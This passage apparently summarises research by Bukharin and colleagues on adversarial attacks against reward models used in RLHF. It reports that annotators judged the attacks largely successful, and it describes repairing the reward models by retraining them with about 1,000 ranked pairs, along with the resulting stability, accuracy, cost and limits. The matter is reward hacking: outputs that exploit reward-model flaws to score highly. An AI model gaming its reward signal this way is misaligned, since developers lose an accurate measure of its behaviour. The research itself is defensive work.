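Human annotators reviewed 50 of these attacks on each of three leading reward models and judged 79 to 100 per cent successful. To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs to its training data, each ranking an ordinary response above an adversarial one, then retrained it from scratch and attacked it again. The attack stopped working after two rounds.

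Language models trained on the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as in ordinary RLHF. In a simulated setting with a known true reward, their best performance was only slightly higher, so the main benefit is stability. The repaired reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, was 84.0 per cent, compared with 83.3 for ordinary training. The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224.

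The adversary cannot find an error that both reward models share, so errors may remain even though it fails after two rounds. Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the language models worse. Bukharin and colleagues think the reward model overfitted to the pairs because they were too alike.
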